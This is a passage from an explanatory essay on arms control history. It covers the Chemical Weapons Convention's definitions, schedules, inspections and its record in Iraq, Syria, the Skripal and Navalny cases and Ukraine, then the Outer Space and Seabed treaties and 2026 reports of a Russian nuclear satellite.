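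Iraq then showed that the Protocol could do little to stop a determined violator. From 1983 it used mustard gas, and later the nerve agent tabun, against Iranian troops, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had been attacked with chemical weapons, and by 1986 the UN was naming Iraq as the attacker. The Security Council deplored the attacks but imposed no sanctions for them. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, and killed an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people.

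### Why Washington and Moscow gave up their stockpiles

By the 1980s neither superpower had much use for gas against the other. Both armies had masks, protective suits and sealed vehicles, so a gas attack in Europe would mostly have slowed the fighting and killed civilians. Both also had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Much of the American stock was in leaking or obsolete munitions, some made for launchers the army had retired. In 1985 Congress ordered these old weapons destroyed while paying for a new type, the binary shell, in which two less dangerous ingredients mix in flight.

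Mikhail Gorbachev wanted lower military spending and better relations with the West. In 1987 he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and his government accepted a 1984 American proposal for inspections anywhere at short notice. American officials had probably not expected the Soviets to agree, and they now began to worry about inspectors at their own secret sites.

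President George H. W. Bush still wanted to keep 2 per cent of the American stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would repeat the NPT's division between states that could keep the weapons and states that could not. In May 1991 Bush dropped this demand and gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The United States and its allies had just defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons, and Iraq had not used its own. A worldwide ban suited the United States because poor countries could make chemical weapons and its own army, the strongest in the world, did not need them.

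Soviet motives are less clear, because Soviet chemists were developing a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, while Gorbachev's diplomats were negotiating. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov made the programme public in the early 1990s, and the Russian authorities arrested him for it.

### Why the chemical industry wanted inspectors

The American chemical industry had helped block the Geneva Protocol in the Senate, yet it lobbied for the 1993 convention. By then its reputation had suffered. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and journalists traced ingredients of Iraq's mustard gas to Western suppliers. Poison gas brought the companies almost no revenue, so a ban would cost them little, and it might stop the public from associating them with the gas.

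Chemical companies also preferred one set of rules to many. Western governments had started to restrict exports of chemicals after Iraq's attacks, and companies expected an international treaty to make the controls more predictable. Company representatives helped negotiators set the thresholds and protect trade secrets, and several countries ran practice inspections at working plants before the text was final. The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it. During the American ratification debate of 1997, the industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty that April, days before it came into force.

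### What counts as a chemical weapon

A list of forbidden substances would not have worked, because some poisonous chemicals also have peaceful uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and phosgene is used to make plastics. A list would also have gone out of date as soon as someone developed a new poison.

The negotiators defined the weapon by its purpose instead. Under Article II, in the text on the OPCW's website, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The same goes for precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

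- peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the drafters wanted the treaty's definition to cover chemicals that nobody had invented yet. The definition also covers chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists, when someone releases it to harm people.

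Police may use tear gas, but Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars using it and other riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

### The lists, and one chemical followed through them

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments declare and where inspectors go. Rautenbach and Kumar, two members of the OPCW's staff, stress in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the schedules do not define a chemical weapon. Which schedule a chemical is on depends on how dangerous it is to the treaty's aims and how much of it civilian industry uses.

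| List | What is on it | Examples | Yearly amount that makes a plant liable to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past weapons and close relatives, with little or no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Special rules; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk, some civilian use | Thiodiglycol, the flame retardant ingredient DMMP | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
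| Schedule 3 | Some risk, large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, triethanolamine | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Everything else made in plants that could switch to weapons | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes |

According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The gap is a little smaller for Schedule 3, where the thresholds are 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection, according to the treaty text on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

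Thiodiglycol is a useful test case because it is both an ordinary industrial liquid and a close precursor of mustard gas. Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances, lists uses in ballpoint ink, textile dyes and paper products. A company could, for example, make 40 tonnes of it a year and sell it all to ink and dye makers.

The stock is legal under the general purpose criterion because its purpose is peaceful and 40 tonnes is a sensible quantity for it. Thiodiglycol belongs to the less dangerous half of Schedule 2, for which the declaration threshold is 1 tonne, so the company reports its output, sales and plans to its government. The government passes these to the OPCW along with national figures for imports and exports. The plant also exceeds the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, so inspectors may visit.

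Inspectors give 48 hours' notice. According to inspection guidance from the UK government (2016), they visit to check that the declaration is accurate and that activity at the site is consistent with the treaty. They tour the plant, compare production records with stocks and shipments, and may take samples. They look in particular for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, in this case mustard gas.

A company in a member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention may sell thiodiglycol to a buyer in any other member state. Since 29 April 2000 it may not sell the chemical to a buyer in a country outside the convention, except in weak mixtures or packaged consumer goods such as ballpoint pens. An outside country may still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, if it certifies what they are for and promises not to pass them on.

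If an army buys the same 40 tonnes to make mustard gas instead of ink, the liquid is a chemical weapon as soon as the army acquires it, even before any gas is made. A state that needs 5 tonnes for dye but keeps 40 in a military depot has a similar problem, because it holds more than that purpose requires. A workshop that buys 500 kg to make mustard gas also breaks the ban, but inspectors would probably never hear of it because the amount is too small to require a declaration.

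### Routine inspections, and the kind nobody has asked for

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). These covered 11 Schedule 1 sites, 49 Schedule 2 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites. The other 130 inspections were at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, which are numerous and can often switch to making other chemicals. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though its head warned that travel costs and security might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme. Several thousand plants are eligible for inspection, so most are not inspected in a given year. This is still far more checking than under the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

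Routine inspections depend on honest declarations, the same weakness that Iraq exposed in nuclear safeguards. To address this, the negotiators created challenge inspections, which let any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment and limit where inspectors walk to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then offer another way to resolve the suspicion.

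No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it knows about the site, and the suspect has days to clean up while the team travels and negotiates access. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused is largely cleared. The accuser can also expect a request in return. Governments with good intelligence have preferred to raise their suspicions privately or publish them, and the longer states go without making a request, the more hostile the first one will seem. The mechanism may still deter some cheating, but a government planning to cheat can see that nobody has used it in almost thirty years.

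States sometimes use milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to answer allegations that chemical weapons were being used in its civil war. The OPCW's head told members in March 2026 that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and that his staff has "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a case.

### What the convention has destroyed

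Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The stockpiles totalled about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished in 2017. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes and finished last, at a plant in Kentucky. Both missed the treaty's original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas near towns proved slow and very expensive.

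The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty that has led to the verified destruction of an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction. But Syria showed that declarations can be incomplete. This claim also leaves out the weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared there.

Four states remained outside the convention in November 2025. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. Of the 193 members, 62 still had no national law to carry out the convention, or only a partial one. This matters because the treaty depends on national police and customs officers to stop private offenders.

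### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal under which Syria would join the convention and give up its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships took out of the country in 2014 to be destroyed elsewhere. The OPCW verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

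Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. Investigators blamed it for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later. In much of the later use, helicopters dropped cylinders or barrels of chlorine. Chlorine is a poor weapon by military standards, but any country can buy it, and inspectors do not look for it on routine inspections.

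A joint UN–OPCW team was initially responsible for identifying the perpetrators, but Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate in late 2017. In June 2018, the convention's members voted to give the OPCW its own investigation team. No country has a veto in the OPCW, which is an advantage over the nuclear system described above. The OPCW team's fifth report, in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people.

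Punishment was slower and lighter. In April 2021 the treaty's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office, the Oman Observer reported. Newsday described it as the first such sanction against any member. The suspension had no visible effect on Assad, who had by then been violating the treaty for years.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, and that the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had settled seven of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets,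 at several undeclared sites.

Syria's new authorities have cooperated with the OPCW, but not always competently. In 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the authorities beforehand to leave everything in place, but when they arrived in January 2026 the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them.

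On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany) records that the Council adopted it by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to declare everything and resolve all the open questions before it regained its rights, and as of late May 2026 it had completed none of these steps. In November 2025, however, the members had let the Council decide in the light of "any progress made". The OPCW cited a "change in circumstances", according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

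The leniency is defensible because the sanction was a response to Assad's obstruction, and a government that hands over tens of thousands of pages of documents deserves different treatment from one that lied for eleven years. But the next violator now knows that the members will waive their own conditions for a government they like.

Destruction has begun on a small scale in Syria. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August 2026 OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under verification in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026). By then Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In November the state news agency SANA announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

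### Novichok, a frog toxin and tear gas

On 4 March 2018 somebody smeared a Novichok nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England, trying to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess died in nearby Amesbury that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it, which was outside their task. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement.

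Novichoks were not on any schedule in 2018. The attack was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers any poison used to kill, but states had no specific duty to declare Novichoks. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty came into force. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed ones but was not listed itself.

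Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog and that chemists can also synthesise. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied that the origin of a poison is irrelevant and that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon. The OPCW has not independently confirmed the five governments' finding.

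At Ukraine's request, the OPCW produced three reports between November 2024 and June 2025 on samples from the war there. Each time, two laboratories working separately found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades or soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected near the front line. Using CS in combat violates the convention, but the OPCW had no mandate to determine who used it, and Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. The United States had already gone further in May 2024, accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this.

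Arias has pointed out that the 2018 vote authorised investigators to name perpetrators only in Syria. Naming them in Ukraine would take a new decision by the members. He also warned in 2025 that states do not have to accept regular inspections of their stocks of riot control agents, so nobody can verify that the gas stays with the police.

Russia has faced modest diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

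### A moral taboo or a weapon of little use?

One common explanation for why states banned gas but kept artillery, which has killed far more people, is that gas was never a very effective weapon. Wind and rain interfere with it, masks reduce its effect, and an army that uses it has to fight in protective suits on contaminated ground. On this view, governments took moral credit for giving up a weapon they hardly wanted.

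In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that this explanation is insufficient, because many weapons were clumsy at first and armies improved them. He traces the special status of gas to the Hague declaration of 1899, when diplomats singled it out before anybody knew how well it would work. That early promise gave people a standard by which to condemn gas in 1915, and the condemnation influenced what soldiers and politicians were willing to prepare for. Price does not think the taboo was purely humane, because it became tied to ideas about how "civilised" states fight one another. This helps explain why Italy's use of gas on Ethiopians provoked less alarm about gas warfare in Europe than it might have.

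The Pacific war is hard to reconcile with the view that countries refrained from using gas because it had little military value. In 1945 Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels, where gas works well, and Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities. The United States was not a party to the Geneva Protocol. General George Marshall raised the idea of using gas, but the United States never used it. Franklin Roosevelt had publicly ruled out first use in 1943 and seems to have found the weapon repugnant. The United States may also have held back because it feared that Japan would retaliate against China and because it lacked gas supplies near the front.

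Iraq and Syria are harder to reconcile with Price's view that the taboo is the main restraint on chemical weapons. Both used gas repeatedly against people who had no masks and could not reply in kind, and Iraq's commanders thought it helped them stop Iranian infantry. Ethiopia and China had been similar victims. If the taboo were the main restraint, it should have protected the weak as well as the strong, but it has protected the weak badly. Price's defenders can reply that violators almost always deny using chemical weapons, though states don't usually deny using artillery, which suggests that violators recognize the taboo. Assad's government denied every attack, and Russia denies responsibility for the Salisbury poisoning.

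The two explanations fit different parts of the story. Low military value better explains why the superpowers could give up nearly 70,000 tonnes between them, and when they did it. It doesn't explain why they spent decades and tens of billions of dollars destroying the weapons under international inspection, or why almost every government agreed to keep no reserve. If the weapons had only been useless, governments would have let them rust without a treaty. The use of tear gas in Ukraine fits both explanations. Tear gas is useful for driving soldiers out of a trench, and it carries much less of the stigma because police forces everywhere use it on their own citizens.

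## Why did states agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed?

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, there were no nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, so nobody had to dismantle anything. By contrast, armies had used poison gas for decades before governments agreed to destroy their stocks of it.

### The explosions of 1962 and the UN resolution of 1963

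On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, the night sky turned red and some street lights failed. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and satellites that flew through them began to break down. Of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or went up in the following weeks, at least a third suffered damage, including Britain's first satellite, as Cotterell recounts in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (2026). The Soviet Union carried out similar tests that autumn, some during the Cuban missile crisis.

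The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in space, but it did not ban leaving an unexploded bomb in orbit. Western governments had sought a ban on military activity in space since the late 1950s, with UN checks on space objects. The Soviet Union refused because it was already testing its first intercontinental missile and planned to launch the first satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty*. For some years, Moscow also made any agreement on space conditional on the removal of American bases near Soviet borders.

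The Soviet Union dropped that condition after the test ban. In September 1963 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that it was ready to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the American ambassador replied that the United States had no intention of putting any there. On 17 October the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* connects the resolution to the Cuban missile crisis. That is plausible, but the damaged satellites had also given both countries a practical reason. By 1963 the United States was photographing Soviet missile sites from orbit and could not easily have obtained that information another way.

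The resolution was not legally binding, but its wording went almost unchanged into Article IV of the treaty that the two governments negotiated three years later. The first American draft of 1966 covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Washington then accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of outer space.

### Why a bomb in orbit was a poor substitute for a missile

In March 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a "global rocket" that could reach the United States from any direction. But the way satellites move makes a bomb waiting in orbit less useful than his boast suggested.

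A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. During each circuit the Earth turns beneath it by about 2,500 km at the equator, so each pass crosses different ground, and a single bomb comes within reach of a given city only a few times a day. Keeping one bomb within reach of Moscow at all times would have required a fleet of satellites. A missile in a silo, by contrast, can be launched at any time and arrives in about half an hour.

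Accuracy was another problem. A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 km per second, so a braking rocket that fired one second late would drop the bomb nearly 8 km beyond its target. The other side could track the satellite for days and prepare to shoot it down. Technicians could not service the warhead, and if its radio failed, nobody could be sure of bringing it down safely. A radio failure was the closest that the weapons covered by either treaty came to being outside human control, but this risk seems to have mattered mostly as one more reason for the military to prefer silos.

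The orbital bomb's one real advantage was surprise. It could come down from a satellite already overhead, leaving missile radars very little time to warn of it. A leader who saw such satellites gathering in a crisis might have decided to fire first. The CNAS report by Scharre and Lamberth lists mass-destruction weapons in space among those that states have tried to regulate because they could make a crisis unstable. Orbital bombs were fairly easy to give up because they would have made both countries more nervous without adding much to either's ability to fight a war.

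### Nobody may own the Moon

In 1966 both superpowers were trying to land people on the Moon, and neither knew who would get there first. A ban on claiming territory protected each of them in case the other won. Article II of the *Outer Space Treaty*, as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, bars national appropriation of outer space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation".

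The rule also made it easier for both countries to operate spy satellites. An aircraft needs permission to cross another country's airspace. If governments had owned the space above their territory in the same way, every satellite would have needed permission from dozens of them.

In 1976, eight poorer countries on or near the equator, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, challenged Article II by claiming ownership of the parts of the geostationary orbit above them. Satellites in this orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, match the Earth's rotation and stay over one spot, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. The eight countries argued, correctly, that the treaty had never defined where outer space begins, and it still doesn't. Other governments rejected the claim and kept placing satellites there without asking permission.

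The treaty restricts military activity much more on the Moon than in orbit. Article IV reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes, and bans military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any kind of weapon there. In the space between them, including Earth orbit, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

### What "place in orbit" forbids and what it leaves free

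Under Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states may not "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also may not install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other manner. The ban begins when the weapon enters orbit, so a country can legally design and build a nuclear-armed satellite and keep it in a warehouse, or launch it without the warhead.

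The ban does not cover long-range missiles, because they fall back to Earth without going into orbit, even if they climb higher than many satellites. Neither superpower would have signed a ban that covered them, since they were central to both arsenals.

The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the term usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which excludes guns, lasers, jammers and interceptors that destroy a target by ramming it. The Soviet Union fitted a cannon to a crewed space station in the 1970s and fired it in orbit without breaking Article IV. The treaty also allows a nuclear reactor that only supplies a satellite with electricity.

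Article IV also does not cover tests of conventional anti-satellite weapons. China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in 2007 and left more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. The United States, India and Russia have also shot down their own satellites. Article IX requires a state to consult others first if it has reason to believe its plans could harmfully interfere with their activities in space, but China did not do so before its 2007 test. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests with missiles launched from Earth, and a large majority of the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea. That promise is separate from the treaty and does not bind Russia, China or India.

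The treaty's drafting makes it hard to read as a ban on all weapons in space, though some analysts conclude that it could be one because it repeatedly emphasises peaceful purposes. The negotiators wrote "exclusively for peaceful purposes" into the sentence about celestial bodies but left it out of the sentence about orbits. When Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, presented Article IV to a UN committee in December 1966, he described it as a commitment about nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons (quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*). Both superpowers had also flown military satellites for years before they signed.

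### The weapon that stopped short of one orbit

While it was negotiating the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union was testing a missile that came very close to what the treaty bans. The missile, called a fractional-orbit bombardment system, was designed to put a warhead into a low orbit, perhaps 150 km up, and use a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. An ordinary Soviet missile would have flown over the Arctic, where American radars could detect it, but a fractional-orbit weapon could take the longer route and approach from the south, where the United States had very little warning equipment.

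Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, disclosed the programme on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force. He said it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete a full orbit and the Soviet Union was not putting real nuclear warheads on its test flights.

The second reason is sound, because Article IV concerns objects that carry nuclear weapons, and a dummy warhead isn't a nuclear weapon. That reason would stop applying once the Soviet Union used the system with real warheads in an attack, but by then a nuclear war would have started and the treaty would hardly have mattered.

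The argument that the weapon would not complete a full orbit is weaker. An object at orbital speed keeps circling until something slows it down, so it is physically in orbit from the first minute, and Article IV does not mention completing an orbit. McNamara's defenders can reply that "place" implies leaving something there, especially since the same sentence also uses "station". The American government also had a political reason to be lenient. It considered the weapon less accurate than an ordinary missile and able to carry only a smaller warhead, and accusing Moscow of cheating could have wrecked a treaty that was a few weeks old.

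The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for fractional-orbit missiles, starting in 1969. In 1979 it agreed with the United States in the SALT II treaty to ban these missiles by name, which suggests that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty did not clearly cover them. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union took the launchers out of service in 1983.

In the summer of 2021, China flew a gliding vehicle most of the way around the world before it came down, and senior American officers compared it to the Soviet system. China described the flight as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. The same two arguments, whether or not they are sound, would apply to a Chinese weapon of this kind.

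### Malta's proposal and two drafts for the sea floor

The seabed negotiations began in August 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. Pardo feared that the few countries with deep-sea technology would divide up the ocean floor and its minerals and use it for military bases. That December the General Assembly set up a committee to study the idea, and the military questions went to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

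Deep-sea technology was advancing quickly. Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, noted that new steels and titanium might let submarines operate at a depth of 20,000 feet, and that nuclear power could keep them there for long periods.

On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that would have banned every military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. The American draft, presented on 22 May, banned only nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, but it applied from three miles out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the drafts differed mainly because the United States was listening for Soviet submarines with equipment fixed to the ocean floor, which it considered essential to its defence. The Soviet draft would have outlawed that equipment. Moscow could therefore present its draft as the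 more peaceful one while asking the United States to give up a valuable advantage.

The two governments also disagreed about inspection. The Soviet draft copied the rule for the Moon, which lets parties visit one another's installations if they grant the same right in return. The Americans answered that nobody had claims on the Moon, while coastal states already claimed parts of the seabed and companies were working on it. They also thought it practically impossible to check the ocean floor for every kind of weapon.

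They argued that a nuclear launch site was different because it would be large, its construction would be hard to hide, and nobody would risk breaking the treaty for only one or two missiles. Simple observation would therefore be enough, which is largely why the treaty could do without inspectors.

The superpowers agreed on a joint draft of the seabed treaty on 7 October 1969, less than seven months after the Soviet proposal. The draft followed the American position on which weapons to ban. Persuading other states took another 14 months and three revisions.

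### Twelve miles, and the right to look

Coastal states feared that a foreign power would put missiles near their shores, but they also feared that foreign ships would use the treaty as an excuse to inspect their oil rigs and cables.

Their claims to the sea made both problems worse, because they ranged from three miles of territorial water to 200. The final text sets a 12-mile limit, measured by the rules of a 1958 convention, and Article IV says that nothing in the treaty supports or weakens any country's position on the law of the sea. When the General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970, by 104 votes to two, El Salvador and Peru still voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries all claimed 200 miles, so they probably objected to any treaty that mentioned a 12-mile limit. France had stayed away from the Geneva talks.

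The Seabed Treaty's ban does not apply to a coastal state within 12 miles of its own coast. Norway could therefore bury a nuclear weapon eight miles offshore without violating the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would prohibit Norway from doing this, but not Russia or the United States.

Submarines are exempt in practice as well. Before ratification, the American government told the Senate that a vessel able to navigate in the water was a ship, even when it rested on the bottom. A vehicle that could only crawl along the seabed would have been illegal.

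Article III gives every party the right to observe what others do on the seabed beyond the zone, as long as it does not interfere with them. A party that sees something suspicious must first consult the state responsible. If doubts remain, the parties concerned can agree on further steps, such as an inspection, and nearby coastal states may take part. As a last resort, a party can go to the Security Council. The article does not give anyone the right to open a sealed installation over its owner's objection.

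Smaller states complained that they could not inspect the deep ocean floor. The negotiators responded by letting them ask another party for help. In practice this meant asking the United States or the Soviet Union, which were also the countries most likely to have placed weapons there.

### Did the treaties ban what nobody wanted?

Critics have long said that the superpowers gave up nothing in these two treaties, and they have a good case if we consider only the time of signing. American and Soviet submarines could already carry missiles under the sea, and they were hard to find because they moved. A missile fixed to the seabed would have lost that advantage, and an orbital bomb was inferior to a missile in a silo. The treaties did not restrict submarines or silos, and both countries kept building more of them.

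Arms control has often succeeded with weapons of this kind. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation based partly on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, concludes that states negotiate arms treaties to gain relative advantage. Bennett lists weapons that are more or less obsolete militarily among the areas where such treaties have worked.

In March 1969, before the seabed talks had produced a treaty, Richard Nixon wrote to his delegation that an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". On this view, the best time to ban a weapon is before anyone wants it, because states give up little by agreeing. Once a weapon exists, it has a budget, a factory and officers whose careers depend on it. The CNAS report cites work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons already in wide military use tend to be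 hard to regulate.

A weakness of Nixon's argument is that nobody can observe whether an arms race would have happened without the treaty. We would expect a seabed free of nuclear weapons if the treaty worked, but also if submarines were simply a better place for them. This is the selection effect again, so we cannot tell from the two treaties' clean record whether they restrained states.

The history of the weapons is better evidence, and it suggests that the critics overstated their point. The Soviet Union wanted the surprise that orbit offers badly enough to build the fractional-orbit system. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia may revive Cold War-era underwater missile program* (2026), the seabed missile that Russia may be developing resembles an old American programme, so American planners had at least considered the idea. States had some interest in both weapons, though not much, and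 that interest could grow when technology or strategy changed.

The critics have a stronger case about what followed. Article V of the Seabed Treaty committed the parties to keep negotiating further measures against an arms race on the seabed. Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 declared the treaty effective, and in 1992 the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva talks, saw no need for a fourth, as NTI records. No further measures followed. The Americans kept their listening equipment, and the broad demilitarisation the Soviet Union had proposed never happened.

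### A Russian nuclear weapon in orbit?

No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit in the treaty's first 59 years. Since 2024, the United States has alleged that Russia is preparing to do so. The suspected purpose is to destroy satellites, which differs from the use military planners considered in the 1960s.

Few satellites were in orbit when Starfish Prime damaged at least eight of them. The European Space Agency now counts about 15,800 working satellites, according to Cotterell, and armies depend on them for communications, navigation and warning of missile attacks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Soviet and Russian planners have treated the destruction of American satellites as part of a wider nuclear war. They invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep their own nuclear deterrent credible. An orbital nuclear weapon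 was a clumsy way to attack a city, but it may look much more attractive for attacking thousands of satellites at once, even though it would also destroy Russian and Chinese ones.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia objected that the text should have called for a ban on all weapons in space, after an amendment to add this had failed. The treaty still binds Russia, but the veto suggests that Russia would also block the Council from acting on a complaint about a real launch.

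In 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The agency repeated the finding in a November 2026 report and warned of the sudden loss of thousands of satellites, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026).

The most specific claim came on 23 November 2026 from the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Citing Western intelligence, they reported that Russia had assembled a satellite called Sputnik-S several years earlier, was storing it near Moscow and could launch it before the end of the year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, a satellite already in orbit that was meant to test the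 effects of radiation.

Many news outlets repeated the German report within days, but they were relaying one investigation with unnamed sources, so their coverage adds little evidence. German military and intelligence spokespeople would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026). Russia's embassy in Berlin called it propaganda and said Russia strictly adheres to the Outer Space Treaty. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) that he saw no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

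The documented record consists of an American assessment that Russia is developing such a weapon, a German report that it is nearly ready, and a firm Russian denial. No launch of Sputnik-S was publicly known at the start of December 2026.

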